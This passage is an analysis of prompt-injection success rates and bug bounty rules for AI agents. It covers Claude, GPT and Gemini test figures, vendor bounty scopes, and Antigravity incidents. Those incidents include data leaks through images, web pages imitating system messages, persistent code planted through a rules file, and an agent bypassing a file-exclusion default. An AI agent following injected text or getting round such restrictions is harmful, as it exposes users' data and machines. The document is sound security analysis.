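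A week after the Windows page first appeared, Microsoft gave a fuller account of a different agent, one that operates its Edge browser. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) covers more of what an entry needs, though it has some of the same gaps:

| Part of the entry | Windows setting | Edge browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| What can happen | Data theft or malware installation | Data theft or unintended transactions |
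| When it applies | Only after an administrator turns the setting on | Only after the user opts in; by default on a curated list of sites, plus any the user approves |
| What reduces it | Separate account and workspace, consent for six folders | No access to saved passwords, downloads or browser settings, plus several detectors |
| Test result | None | None |
| Who bears the loss | Not stated | Not stated |
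| What would end this | Not stated, though Microsoft promises more controls before general release | Not stated, though Microsoft promises to report on two defences still in testing |

The Edge post is better because it says what an attacker can't get even after manipulating the model. The agent cannot fill in a saved password, open a file on the user's computer or grant a website access to the camera. For other risks, Microsoft asks users to be "vigilant" but gives no attack success rate, so they can't judge how much care to take.

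### From one attempt to many

The "0.5%" in the mail assistant's entry is the share of single attempts that succeeded. An owner might misread it as the chance of ever coming to harm, but attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

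Real attempts are not independent, and the table below shows how much that matters by comparing the formula with published measurements. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for Opus 4.6 are from VentureBeat and were measured while the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. The other two rows are from the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Opus 5 in July 2026.

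| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overshoots every time because it applies the average success rate to every scenario, although the rates differ. Suppose an attack never works in half the scenarios and works 2% of the time in the other half. The average is 1%, but the chance of a success within 100 attempts is about 43%, because repeated attempts never succeed in half the scenarios. For any given average, such differences can only lower the chance of a success. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, provided the attacker keeps making the same sort of attempt. An attacker who learns from each failure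 can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Because successes cluster like this, an entry needs both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken at least once. In a coding test, an automated attacker called Shade, built by the security firm Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. According to Anthropic, it succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts but broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once. A vendor that published only the 0.56% figure would mislead anyone whose work resembles one of those 13 scenarios.

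Clustering also changes which users are harmed. An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that every attack fools 1% of users' agents, or that 1% of attacks fool every user's agent. In the second case, most users are safe until an attacker finds an attack that works and can send it to all of them. Anthropic describes this danger in its September 2026 system card for the models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, noting that an attacker doesn't need to pick a victim because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. The expected number of victims is the same in both cases, but a vendor preparing for the worst case should plan for all of them being hit at once.

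### No successes in 720 attempts

In Anthropic's best-known result, Trajectory Labs recorded no successful attempts against Opus 5 and two other Claude models in auto mode, with ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios. Willison called these "big claims" and reported that someone named Thariq had suggested on Twitter that "we should have called this post 'defeating the lethal trifecta'".

Even after 720 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. If the rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability that all 720 fail is (1 − p)^720. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.42%, and higher rates would make 720 failures even less likely, so 0.42% is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

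But ten attempts in one scenario are not independent, because a model that detects a fake invoice the first time will probably detect it the other nine. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper bound rises to about 4.1%, so the result is consistent with an attack working in roughly one in 25 scenarios of this kind. Ten attempts may also be too few to expose a weakness, since an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of failing all ten.

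Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then used them on the newer ones. Anthropic stresses that the new models had not been exposed to them before, which is a fair response to the suspicion that it had trained for the test. But it also means that nobody in this evaluation was adapting attacks to Opus 5. Rehberger's later attack on auto mode, the subject of Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), was not in the test set.

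The test also shows less about auto mode than the headline suggests. With permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, the latest Claude models let through only 0.09% of the attacks on average, which is 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Auto mode therefore had very little left to stop, and a drop from two successes to none could easily be luck.

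The system card for Opus 5 has better evidence for auto mode. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios, with and without its safeguards. Attacks on Mythos 5, a sister model, succeeded 29.7% of the time with the safeguards off and never with auto mode on. For Opus 4.8 the rate fell from 31.5% to 0.08%. In this test, the low rates for these two models clearly came mostly from the safeguards rather than from the models' own resistance. For Opus 5 the rate fell from 3.70% to zero, and The Decoder's headline said the model may have "solved" browser-based prompt injection. If each scenario counts as one observation, zero successes in 129 gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate.

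Two other figures for auto mode measure the classifier itself. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, and its miss rate across the whole set fell from 12% to 7%. The company warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The rates are higher than zero because these tests start with a dangerous action that only the classifier can stop, whereas in the injection tests an attacker first has to fool the model. The 7% and 11% are therefore the relevant figures for a developer who worries about Claude making a mistake on its own.

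An accepted-risk entry for auto mode could fit in a few lines. It would include the 720 attempts, the 72 scenarios, the July 2026 date, the fact that the attacks came from work on an older model, the upper bound of about 4% for new scenarios of the same kind, and the classifier's own miss rates. Anthropic has published all of this except the upper bound, and it states that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

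### How a stronger attacker changed the rate

The September system card shows that the measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on the attacker. Anthropic again tested Opus 5 on the 40 coding scenarios, and the original Shade attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan had built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same model and scenarios, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. Anthropic's probes, which scan incoming text for injected instructions, cut the rate to 18.21%, but the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

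Anthropic regards this as a stress test. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test, and a real attacker rarely knows the target so well or gets 200 attempts without being noticed. That view is reasonable, and ordinary developers should not expect a 91% rate. But criminals can train attackers too, and many agents do predictable work in well-known software. Anthropic's coding results cover the probes but not the auto mode classifier, so they don't show how auto mode would fare against the stronger attacker. To its credit, Anthropic published the result and plans to make this attacker its main coding benchmark.

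The mail assistant's 0.5% rate depends on the skill of one team of testers as well as on the product, so the entry mentions that the testers could revise their attacks. If the vendor hires a better team next year, the rate may rise even if the product has improved.

### Why the laboratories' rates are not comparable

Customers would like to compare injection success rates across companies and pick the lowest, but few companies publish enough for that. In early 2026, a VentureBeat headline described one AI developer as publishing the numbers. The article's example of good practice was the Opus 4.6 system card, which breaks out success rates by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards. OpenAI also documents injection resistance for its models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, quotes researchers who found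 comparable declines in resistance in the GPT-5.5 documentation and Anthropic's card. They accuse Anthropic of reporting its decline quietly beneath a reassuring headline.

Most of the figures comparing models come from a benchmark that Gray Swan developed with government institutes in Britain and the United States and with several AI developers. In Anthropic's July card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. By September the benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios to 37. On the new version, Anthropic reported 4.8% for Opus 5, more than double the July figure, and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company. A customer who compared Opus 5's July rate with Gemini's September rate would greatly overstate the difference between the models.

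The test conditions differ even within one edition. Anthropic's models ran without defences specific to prompt injection, while the other companies' models ran through their public services, which may include such defences. Gray Swan collects its attacks in public competitions, and models targeted in a competition tend to do worse afterwards because people wrote the attacks with them in mind. For this reason, Anthropic marked one Gemini model as not directly comparable in July and left such models out in September.

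Sometimes a result listed under one model's name mostly measures another model. When Fable 5.1's safety classifier flags a request as possible hacking, Anthropic can pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the original Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, so the 9.26% attack success rate listed for Fable 5.1 is almost entirely the older model's. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. It is right to test the combination because customers get both models, but readers can learn little about Fable 5.1 itself from the figure.

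Measurements can also be wrong. Gray Swan discovered that the model had been able to reason before answering in some earlier runs labelled "without thinking". The rate for Opus 5 operating a computer without thinking was 0.39% in the July card and 3.57% in September, after the setting was corrected. A vendor that had copied the July figure into its contract would have had to raise it about ninefold.

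Companies also calculate attack success rates differently. For Opus 4.5 in the browser, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. It counted only attacks that the model encountered, leaving out cases where the agent never opened the hostile page. A laboratory that included those cases would report a lower rate for the same behaviour.

The fairest comparisons run the same attacks on two products on the same day. Trajectory Labs did this with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, giving both an identical connection to the browser. Of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic review on and 19.03% with full access. The attacks were originally attacks on a Claude model, which if anything should have favoured OpenAI. However, Anthropic commissioned and published the test. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' own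 browser extensions, and OpenAI had updated its review feature by the time the results appeared.

A vendor's results are easier to compare over time if it keeps running the old test after introducing a harder one. Anthropic did this in September by reporting both versions of Shade. It has since released another model, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a further section on prompt injection in that model's card. The mail assistant's vendor has to repeat the same 60 scenarios because its promise to turn off automatic replies depends on how many of them break. Its threshold also has to allow for chance. If the true rate stayed at 3 scenarios in 60, more than 6 would break in only about 3% of repeat tests, but more than 3 would break in about 35%. A threshold of more than 3 would therefore often turn the feature off when nothing had changed.

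## Setting the rules of the bug bounty

In the mail assistant's contract, the vendor promises that no reply goes to a stranger until the owner confirms the address. Suppose a researcher finds a message that gets a reply past this check and reports it to the vendor's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. The programme's rules exclude "prompt injection", so the vendor closes the report without payment, even though the flaw breaks a firm promise in the contract.

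The scope of a bug bounty programme, the list of findings it accepts, rewards or excludes, shows how the vendor interprets its own security contract. A vendor that pays for a finding generally concedes that something it promised has failed. Exclusions are harder to interpret, because the vendor may have accepted the risk, may already be fixing the flaw, or may want the report sent to a different team. Outsiders can't tell which unless the vendor gives its reasons.

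### Scope by attack and scope by harm

A vendor can define the scope of its bug bounty by listing attacks, such as prompt injection or jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its content rules). Or it can list harms, such as one customer reading another's data, and accept reports of any way to cause them.

Bounty rules that list attacks are quick to write and apply, but one technique can have very different results. Through prompt injection, a hostile email might make the mail assistant end its summary with a limerick or send a year's invoices to a thief. The vendor may never hear about the theft if it excludes prompt injection from the bounty, but including it means also paying for reports of changes as minor as the limerick.

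Defining the bounty's scope by harm stays closer to the contract, but the rules must also list the accepted risks. For example, an owner may suffer as much when a contact obtains their invoices as when a stranger does, but the vendor promised only to hold replies to strangers. Such rules also make more work for researchers, who have to demonstrate damage in a live product without hurting anyone.

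Google (2023) first published its criteria for AI reports as a table organized by type of attack, but whether a report qualified usually depended on the attack's result. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still contained that table in March 2025. An injection qualified if it was invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. Jailbreaking a model in one's own session did not qualify. Extracting the system prompt, the hidden instructions a vendor gives its model, qualified only if the prompt contained sensitive information.

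### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the public rules for reporting flaws at 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market-research firm, and searched bounty platforms, the web and the companies' own sites for a policy. They found that 40% of the companies ran bounties, 16% accepted reports under published rules without paying, and a smaller group gave only a contact address. For the remaining 96 companies (36%), they found no way to report a flaw, though about a quarter of these had a page about security.

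Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The makers of models did best, at 48%. Piao and colleagues then counted how often those 48 policies put a given kind of finding in or out of scope. These are some of the counts:

| Finding | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
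| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

When a policy described a finding by the security goal it violated, the finding was in scope in 29 of 32 cases. Piao and colleagues take this as evidence that AI flaws fit ordinary disclosure rules, as long as vendors judge them by their results. If a command leaks customer data, it shouldn't matter whether the command went to a database or a language model. The argument is sound, but the counts add little to it, because almost no company would publish a rule that accepts one customer reading another's data. The figures for prompt injection are more informative because vendors disagreed about it, and a researcher could not have guessed a vendor's position without reading its policy.

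The numbers are small, and the reported percentages are inconsistent. Piao and colleagues give an acceptance rate for hallucination of 17% in their introduction and 14% in their results, and for harmful output they give 45% and then 42%. The counts in their table work out to 14% and 45%, so the counts are safer to use than the reported percentages.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. Piao and colleagues put 115 vendors in a "silent" group, including Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, but Cursor has fixed a flaw that let an injection run code on a user's machine. Only seven vendors refused AI reports outright, and one of them, the bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary. The researchers also couldn't see private programmes, which show their rules only to the people they invite.

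Vendors that addressed AI in their policies tended to have fuller policies in other respects. For example, 67% of their policies offered a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of policies that didn't address AI. Of 33 bounties with public prices for AI findings, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

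The researchers finished collecting policies in August 2025, and some of those policies have since changed. At that time, OpenAI sent AI issues to an unpaid channel outside its bounty, and Google handled them in its programme for abuse issues.

### The reasons for leaving things out

Piao and colleagues also recorded why vendors exclude AI findings. Eight vendors wanted more evidence of impact. Seven regarded the result as expected behaviour from a model, which Skyscanner called "acceptable behavior". Five said researchers could not reproduce the finding consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch it.

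Some of these reasons belong in the contract. A vendor that calls a result expected, or the risk low, has accepted that risk and should publish an entry for it. GitHub was direct about this when it wrote that it would "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off". Requirements to show impact or reproducibility are standards of proof. A report can fail to meet them and still describe a real flaw, so its rejection does not mean that users are safe.

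The least convincing argument for excluding model security issues from a bounty is that they can't be patched. OpenAI wrote at the time that these issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", which is fair as a description of the model. But a vendor can often fix the product around the model, for instance by holding a message until the user confirms it, and it can only do so once somebody has told it where the damage occurs.

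Google's rules distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features", a phrase Piao and colleagues chose for their title. One example is an app that lets people check which of their contacts already use it. Spammers could use unlimited lookups to build a database of targets. Google's answer is to keep the feature and limit how many lookups anyone can make.

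Piao and colleagues cite the phrase as typical of how vendors justify putting harmful content out of scope. In Google's rules, however, it introduced a programme that paid up to $13,337 for reports of abuse risks. Google did exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations from that programme, but for other reasons, such as that they are confined to the user's own session. A vendor can admit that a risk comes with a feature and still pay to learn how someone could exploit it on a large scale.

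Few vendors pay for reports of harmful or false content itself. According to Piao and colleagues, such content accounts for 41% of publicly reported AI incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept it as a vulnerability. News coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, since reporters are more likely to cover a chatbot's offensive answer than a quiet data leak. Piao and colleagues recommend a separate channel and continuing measurement rather than putting all such content in scope. That seems right for failures that need no attacker.

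### Microsoft and Google judge the result

Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI flaws, which its security staff use as a guideline when sorting incoming reports. In the June 2026 version, a prompt injection is critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or take privileged actions as that user, without the victim doing anything (a "zero-click" attack). If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to important. Staff also consider how easy the attack is.

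The difference between the two ratings is less clear for agents than for ordinary software. If the mail assistant prepares its summary on a schedule, an attack through a hostile message requires no action from the owner. If the owner asks for the summary each morning, Microsoft could count that request as an interaction, even though the owner did nothing careless and had no chance to notice the attack. A vendor that borrows this table should specify whether normal use of the product counts as a click.

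Microsoft does not consider extraction of a system prompt a vulnerability, whereas Google's 2025 table made an exception for prompts containing sensitive information. Microsoft's position implies that a system prompt is not a safe place for a password. Microsoft does, however, rate theft of a model's confidential design or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as critical.

Google moved AI reports into a separate bug bounty programme in October 2025. The programme pays for some attacks that use prompt injection, although some of the coverage made its scope look narrower. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, but it also says the programme covers attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information without the user's approval. OODA Loop's *Google’s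 AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's own examples of qualifying bugs: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and an injection that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

So Google excludes injection that only changes what the model writes and accepts injection that affects a victim. Google would have avoided the confusion by not naming the attack in its exclusions.

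*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains why Google wants complaints about content to go through the feedback button in each product. The button records details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. That is a good reason to separate content complaints from bug bounty reports, but it means that researchers aren't paid for documenting a content failure, even if the work takes a week.

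The new programme pays up to $20,000 for reports of flaws that let an attacker change a victim's account or data in flagship products such as Search and Gmail, and up to $15,000 for flaws that allow theft of sensitive data. Bonuses can raise the maximum to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Much of the money so far may have gone to invited researchers. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that a hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 led to more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. That October, Google put its total payments for AI findings at just over $430,000. If both figures count the same awards, the Tokyo event accounted for about nine-tenths of the total.

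### OpenAI pays for reliable attacks

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as conventional security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. To qualify, an attack must work at least 50% of the time. The company had previously held that such issues didn't suit a bounty.

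The products covered include OpenAI's browser and its coding agent, Codex. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* adds that OpenAI accepts flaws in connectors and MCP integrations that could cause material harm. This helps researchers, who often can't tell which company is responsible for a fault between an agent and an outside tool. At launch, the top reward was $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible findings submitted with suggested mitigations. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI has since raised its bug bounty payments and now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings.

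Jailbreaks are out of scope for OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, but the company runs private campaigns for the ones that concern it most. In its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), vetted specialists looked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biological-safety questions, and they had to keep their findings confidential. There are good reasons not to publish such a prompt, but the confidentiality terms also keep customers from learning how the tests went. Customers who read only the public rules could wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't regard jailbreaks as a problem.

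### What Anthropic leaves to the user

Anthropic runs its bug bounty on HackerOne. The policy dated 7 May 2026 limits the programme to flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives an email address for reporting them. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so a researcher who uses hostile text to get Claude Code past a restriction has to report the finding as a fault in the restriction. Anthropic would probably accept the report, since it fixed a similar flaw in early 2026, but the policy should state whether such findings are in scope.

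Claude Code's auto-accept-edits mode, which is separate from its classifier-based auto mode, lets the agent modify every file in its working folder. Other software on the machine may run some of those files. Anthropic does not consider this behaviour a vulnerability and says it "is the responsibility of the user" who turned the mode on.

This is a good description of an accepted risk because it identifies the setting, the danger and the person who bears it. Users might well not have guessed the danger themselves, because permission to edit files sounds much safer than permission to run programs. But a developer who doesn't hunt for bugs has little reason to read a bounty policy. If the vendor of the mail assistant made an owner responsible for some setting, it would need to tell the owner when they turned the setting on.

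In the same policy, Anthropic also discloses that it is working on a general fix for ways to bypass the prompt that asks permission before Claude Code runs a command. Until the fix is finished, Anthropic will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. This is a reasonable way to avoid paying repeatedly for one underlying fault, and users can at least learn from the policy that the prompt has weaknesses. A list of affected versions and a workaround would help them more.

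Under the policy, a researcher may receive $100 if their report leads Anthropic to document a security risk, which rewards work on the security contract itself. Other vendors could usefully copy this provision, but it creates an awkward incentive. Anthropic decides whether to fix a reported risk or document it, and documenting it will usually be cheaper. A vendor could reduce this temptation by publishing its reasons whenever it documents a reported risk without fixing it.

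### Testing the 50% rule

An attack that works 8% of the time falls far short of OpenAI's threshold, yet an attacker who tries it 1,000 times can expect about 80 successes. Even against one person, nine independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one success | Meets the 50% rule? |
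|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5 | Yes |
| 8% | 80 | 36 | No |
| 1% | 10 | 299 | No |

OpenAI's announcement didn't explain the threshold, but the table suggests it may be meant to limit the work of checking reports. Someone has to reproduce each attack, then try it again after the fix. Five attempts are usually enough for an attack that succeeds half the time. At 8%, the same confidence takes 36 attempts before the fix and another 36 after it. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but in practice successes may cluster.

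In 20 tries of the attack that works 8% of the time, a researcher has about an 81% chance of recording at least one success, and that recording would look the same as one of an attack that always works. If the rules require a success rate, the researcher has to report the failures too.

The people who run bounty programmes are also short of time. In October 2026 Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). GitHub had split its programme into a public and a private scheme that July, after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). These cases support careful screening in general more than they support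 a 50% threshold, because Google's problem was invalid reports, and someone who invents a flaw can also invent a 90% success rate.

The case against the rule is that attackers don't need an attack to work reliably. If one email fails, they can send another, and an agent that ignores a hostile message may not tell its owner that one arrived. The rule also excludes more attacks as models improve, even if its wording stays the same. If retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 20%, the attack drops out of scope, although a criminal who emails enough people can still reach many victims. Researchers then have less reason to report the attacks that remain.

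OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify how many attempts count. Over ten attempts, an attack that works half the time will get at least five successes only about 62% of the time, so luck would decide many borderline reports. A researcher with a less reliable attack may have other options. OpenAI can move a report to its security bounty, and it considers some flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. But a researcher can't depend on either option when deciding whether to spend weeks on an attack that works 8% of the time.

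A threshold is a defensible way to decide which reports staff handle first, but a poor way to decide which attacks matter, because it leaves out how many people an attacker can reach and how much each of them could lose. Google's old abuse rules had a better structure, a grid that combined impact with probability. A high-impact finding earned up to $13,337 if its probability was high and $1,337 if it was low. Google judged probability by the conditions an attacker needed and the chance that the victim would notice, but a vendor could use measured success rates instead.

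### Rules for the mail assistant

The mail assistant's vendor can ask for different proof depending on what it promised. One verified exception is enough to disprove a flat promise. For the accepted risk, a report is valuable if it shows that the published rate of 0.5% understates the danger. Its rules might look like this:

| Finding | Decision | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| A reply reaches a stranger without confirmation, by any route | Full reward | One success that the vendor can verify |
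| The assistant changes the contacts or its own settings | Full reward | One success that the vendor can verify |
| A contact's message draws private information into a reply | Smaller reward if the attack works far more often than the published rate | At least 4 successes in 100 consecutive attempts, with a full record |
| The assistant skips confirmation when a reply has several recipients | No reward while this is on the list of known issues | None, unless the report shows a different cause |
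| A summary is wrong although nobody attacked it | Sent to product feedback | None |

The requirement of four successes in 100 is low enough to admit the 8% attack, which would meet it about 96% of the time if the attempts were independent. An attack that worked at the published rate of 0.5% would meet it only about once in 600 tests. The attempts have to be consecutive so that a researcher can't run thousands and submit the luckiest hundred.

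Checking 100 attempts by hand would take too long, so the vendor should provide a test mailbox and a tool that runs them automatically. The vendor can then repeat the researcher's test on its own copy, and run it again after a repair to check the result. Building these tools costs money, so a small company might reasonably start with a higher threshold. It should say publicly that the threshold reflects how much its staff can investigate, and leave the accepted risk in the contract unchanged.

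The bounty also has to cover the model the vendor buys from another company. Piao and colleagues note that researchers may not know which model an application uses or where to report a flaw in it. The mail assistant's vendor should accept reports of model flaws itself, forward them to the supplier and tell the researcher it has done so. If hostile text gets a reply past the address check, the vendor owes the full reward whichever company trained the model, because the check is part of the vendor's mail program.

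## Answering a report that describes expected behaviour

Some reports describe harm that the contract doesn't promise to prevent. Suppose a researcher shows the vendor that a stranger's message can make the mail assistant leave a bank's fraud alert out of the morning summary. No mail has gone to a stranger, and the contract already lists the accuracy of summaries as unprotected, so the vendor could close the report as expected behaviour. But an owner who had read that hostile messages can distort summaries would probably think of a wrong figure, not a missing message, so the vendor should correct the contract to say that summaries can also omit messages.

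### From the report to the answer

Once the vendor has reproduced the attack, it can work through four steps in order:

1. Look for a published promise that the attack broke. The label on a setting and the documentation of a default count as promises, as well as the contract itself. If the attack broke one, the vendor fixes the flaw, credits the researcher and tells users which versions are affected.
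2. If it broke none, check whether the vendor had already published the risk. An entry counts only if it covers the same harm under the same settings. The vendor then sends the researcher the entry and the date it first appeared.
3. If no entry covers the report, publish one or widen an existing one, with a date and credit to the researcher. The vendor can still decide to remove the danger, and should then list it as a known issue until it has done so.
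4. Decide on the reward last, under the bounty rules that applied when the report arrived.

The report of the missing fraud alert reaches the third step. The vendor adds the risk of omissions to the entry on summaries and advises owners not to rely on the summary for urgent mail.

A vendor that promises very little has few promises to break, but this procedure requires it to publish an entry for each refusal, so customers can see how long the list has become. Some protections are also so basic that users rely on them without being told. The mail assistant's contract never promises that a stranger can't empty the mailbox, but the vendor should still treat a report that one can as a broken promise.

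Vendors often run together three answers that commit them to different things:

| Answer | What it means | What the vendor still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Not a flaw | The product kept its promises | A published entry, if users could come to harm |
| Already known | The flaw is real, but somebody found it earlier | The date of the earlier finding, a workaround and the status of the fix |
| Outside the reward scheme | The vendor won't pay, whether or not the flaw is real | The rule it applied, and delivery of the report to people who can act on it |

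A vendor may pay for a report of behaviour it considers intended, or confirm a flaw and pay nothing. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) lists a report that the Gmail app for Android could display a misleading recipient address. Google paid $500 for the report but marked the behaviour as working as intended.

### Antigravity's first week

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with AI agents that write software, run commands and browse the web, on 18 November 2025. It is based on Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed. Johann Rehberger's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published on Embrace The Red, describes five weaknesses in Antigravity, several of which he had reported to Windsurf in May 2025. Google began publishing a list of known issues only after researchers started sending reports. Rehberger guesses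 that the launch caught Google's security team off guard.

In an early report, a researcher known as P1njc70r showed that hidden instructions could make Antigravity leak data through an image it displayed. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, quotes P1njc70r as saying that Google was aware of the issue and had "flagged my report as intended behavior". Willison also notes that Google was working to fix the issues on its list of known issues, which were ineligible for rewards. Companies don't normally fix intended behaviour, so users could not tell from these two statements whether to wait for a patch.

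Adam Swanda reported a different weakness on 19 November. A web page could imitate the messages that Antigravity sends to its own model, and the agent would follow the page's instructions. Google replied a day later that this was intended behaviour and pointed him to the known issue about leaks through images. In the account preserved in AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), Swanda calls that issue "a little different from this bug in terms of impact", but accepts that Google may want to treat all indirect injection as one risk.

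That is a defensible way to organise a contract, but here it would have hidden a useful repair. Swanda recommends stripping the imitation messages from incoming pages. His attack succeeded every time with them and less often without them, so stripping them would have made the attack less reliable without ending the underlying risk.

The security company Mindgard also sent Google a report on 19 November. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) explains that a malicious project could plant code that ran every time Antigravity started, even after the user had closed the project or reinstalled the program. The user first had to mark the project as trusted, but Antigravity's agent would not work in an untrusted one. The attack succeeded with automatic commands and the agent's access to files outside the project turned off.

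Google closed this report after two days, giving all three answers at once. It marked the report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", said it already knew about the issue, and added that only first reports of technical vulnerabilities qualified for the reward programme. Mindgard objected that the list did not cover its finding, and Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November, after Mindgard had published its account, Google wrote that it had filed a bug with the product team. It initially judged the issue not severe enough for a reward, but said a panel would look again.

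The first step of the triage procedure would have caught the mistake. Antigravity had a setting that was supposed to keep the agent out of files outside the project, but the agent wrote to one anyway. Google might have argued that its documentation also gave the agent access to the application's own folder, but the documentation named a different folder from the one Antigravity used, so it needed correcting too.

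Mindgard's argument that this was not prompt injection is weaker. Mindgard reasons that the agent was following legitimate instructions, because Antigravity was designed to obey the rules file in a trusted project. But a rules file written by a stranger could equally well count as untrusted input. The dispute matters little if the vendor judges by the result, because the list described leaked data and unwanted commands but not code that survives reinstallation.

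### What the known-issues list told users

Google's list had two entries. The first covered data leaks through indirect prompt injection, and Google acknowledged that although the agent was cautious with sensitive files, "there's no enforcement". The second covered code execution when Antigravity could run commands automatically, and Google asked people to file a report if an attack worked with automatic execution off. That condition is the best part of the list, because it separates a risk Google had disclosed from a result it wanted to hear about. Mindgard's attack met the condition, but Google still closed the report at first.

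Both entries excluded Antigravity's browser agent, according to the text Mindgard copied. Willison read the page as including attacks through that agent, so the page's scope was evidently easy to misread. The exclusion mattered because PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, published the same week, showed how the browser agent could be used to steal passwords and code. PromptArmor, a security company, did not report the attack privately because Google had indicated that it already knew about data leaks, so the list seems to have deterred a report of an attack it didn't cover.

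That report would have given Google something specific to fix. Antigravity limited its browser agent to approved sites, but the default list included one where anybody can create an address and see what is sent to it. Google could remove that site without solving prompt injection. Another default was meant to stop the agent from reading files that the user had excluded from version control, which often contain passwords, but the agent got around it by reading the file through the command line.

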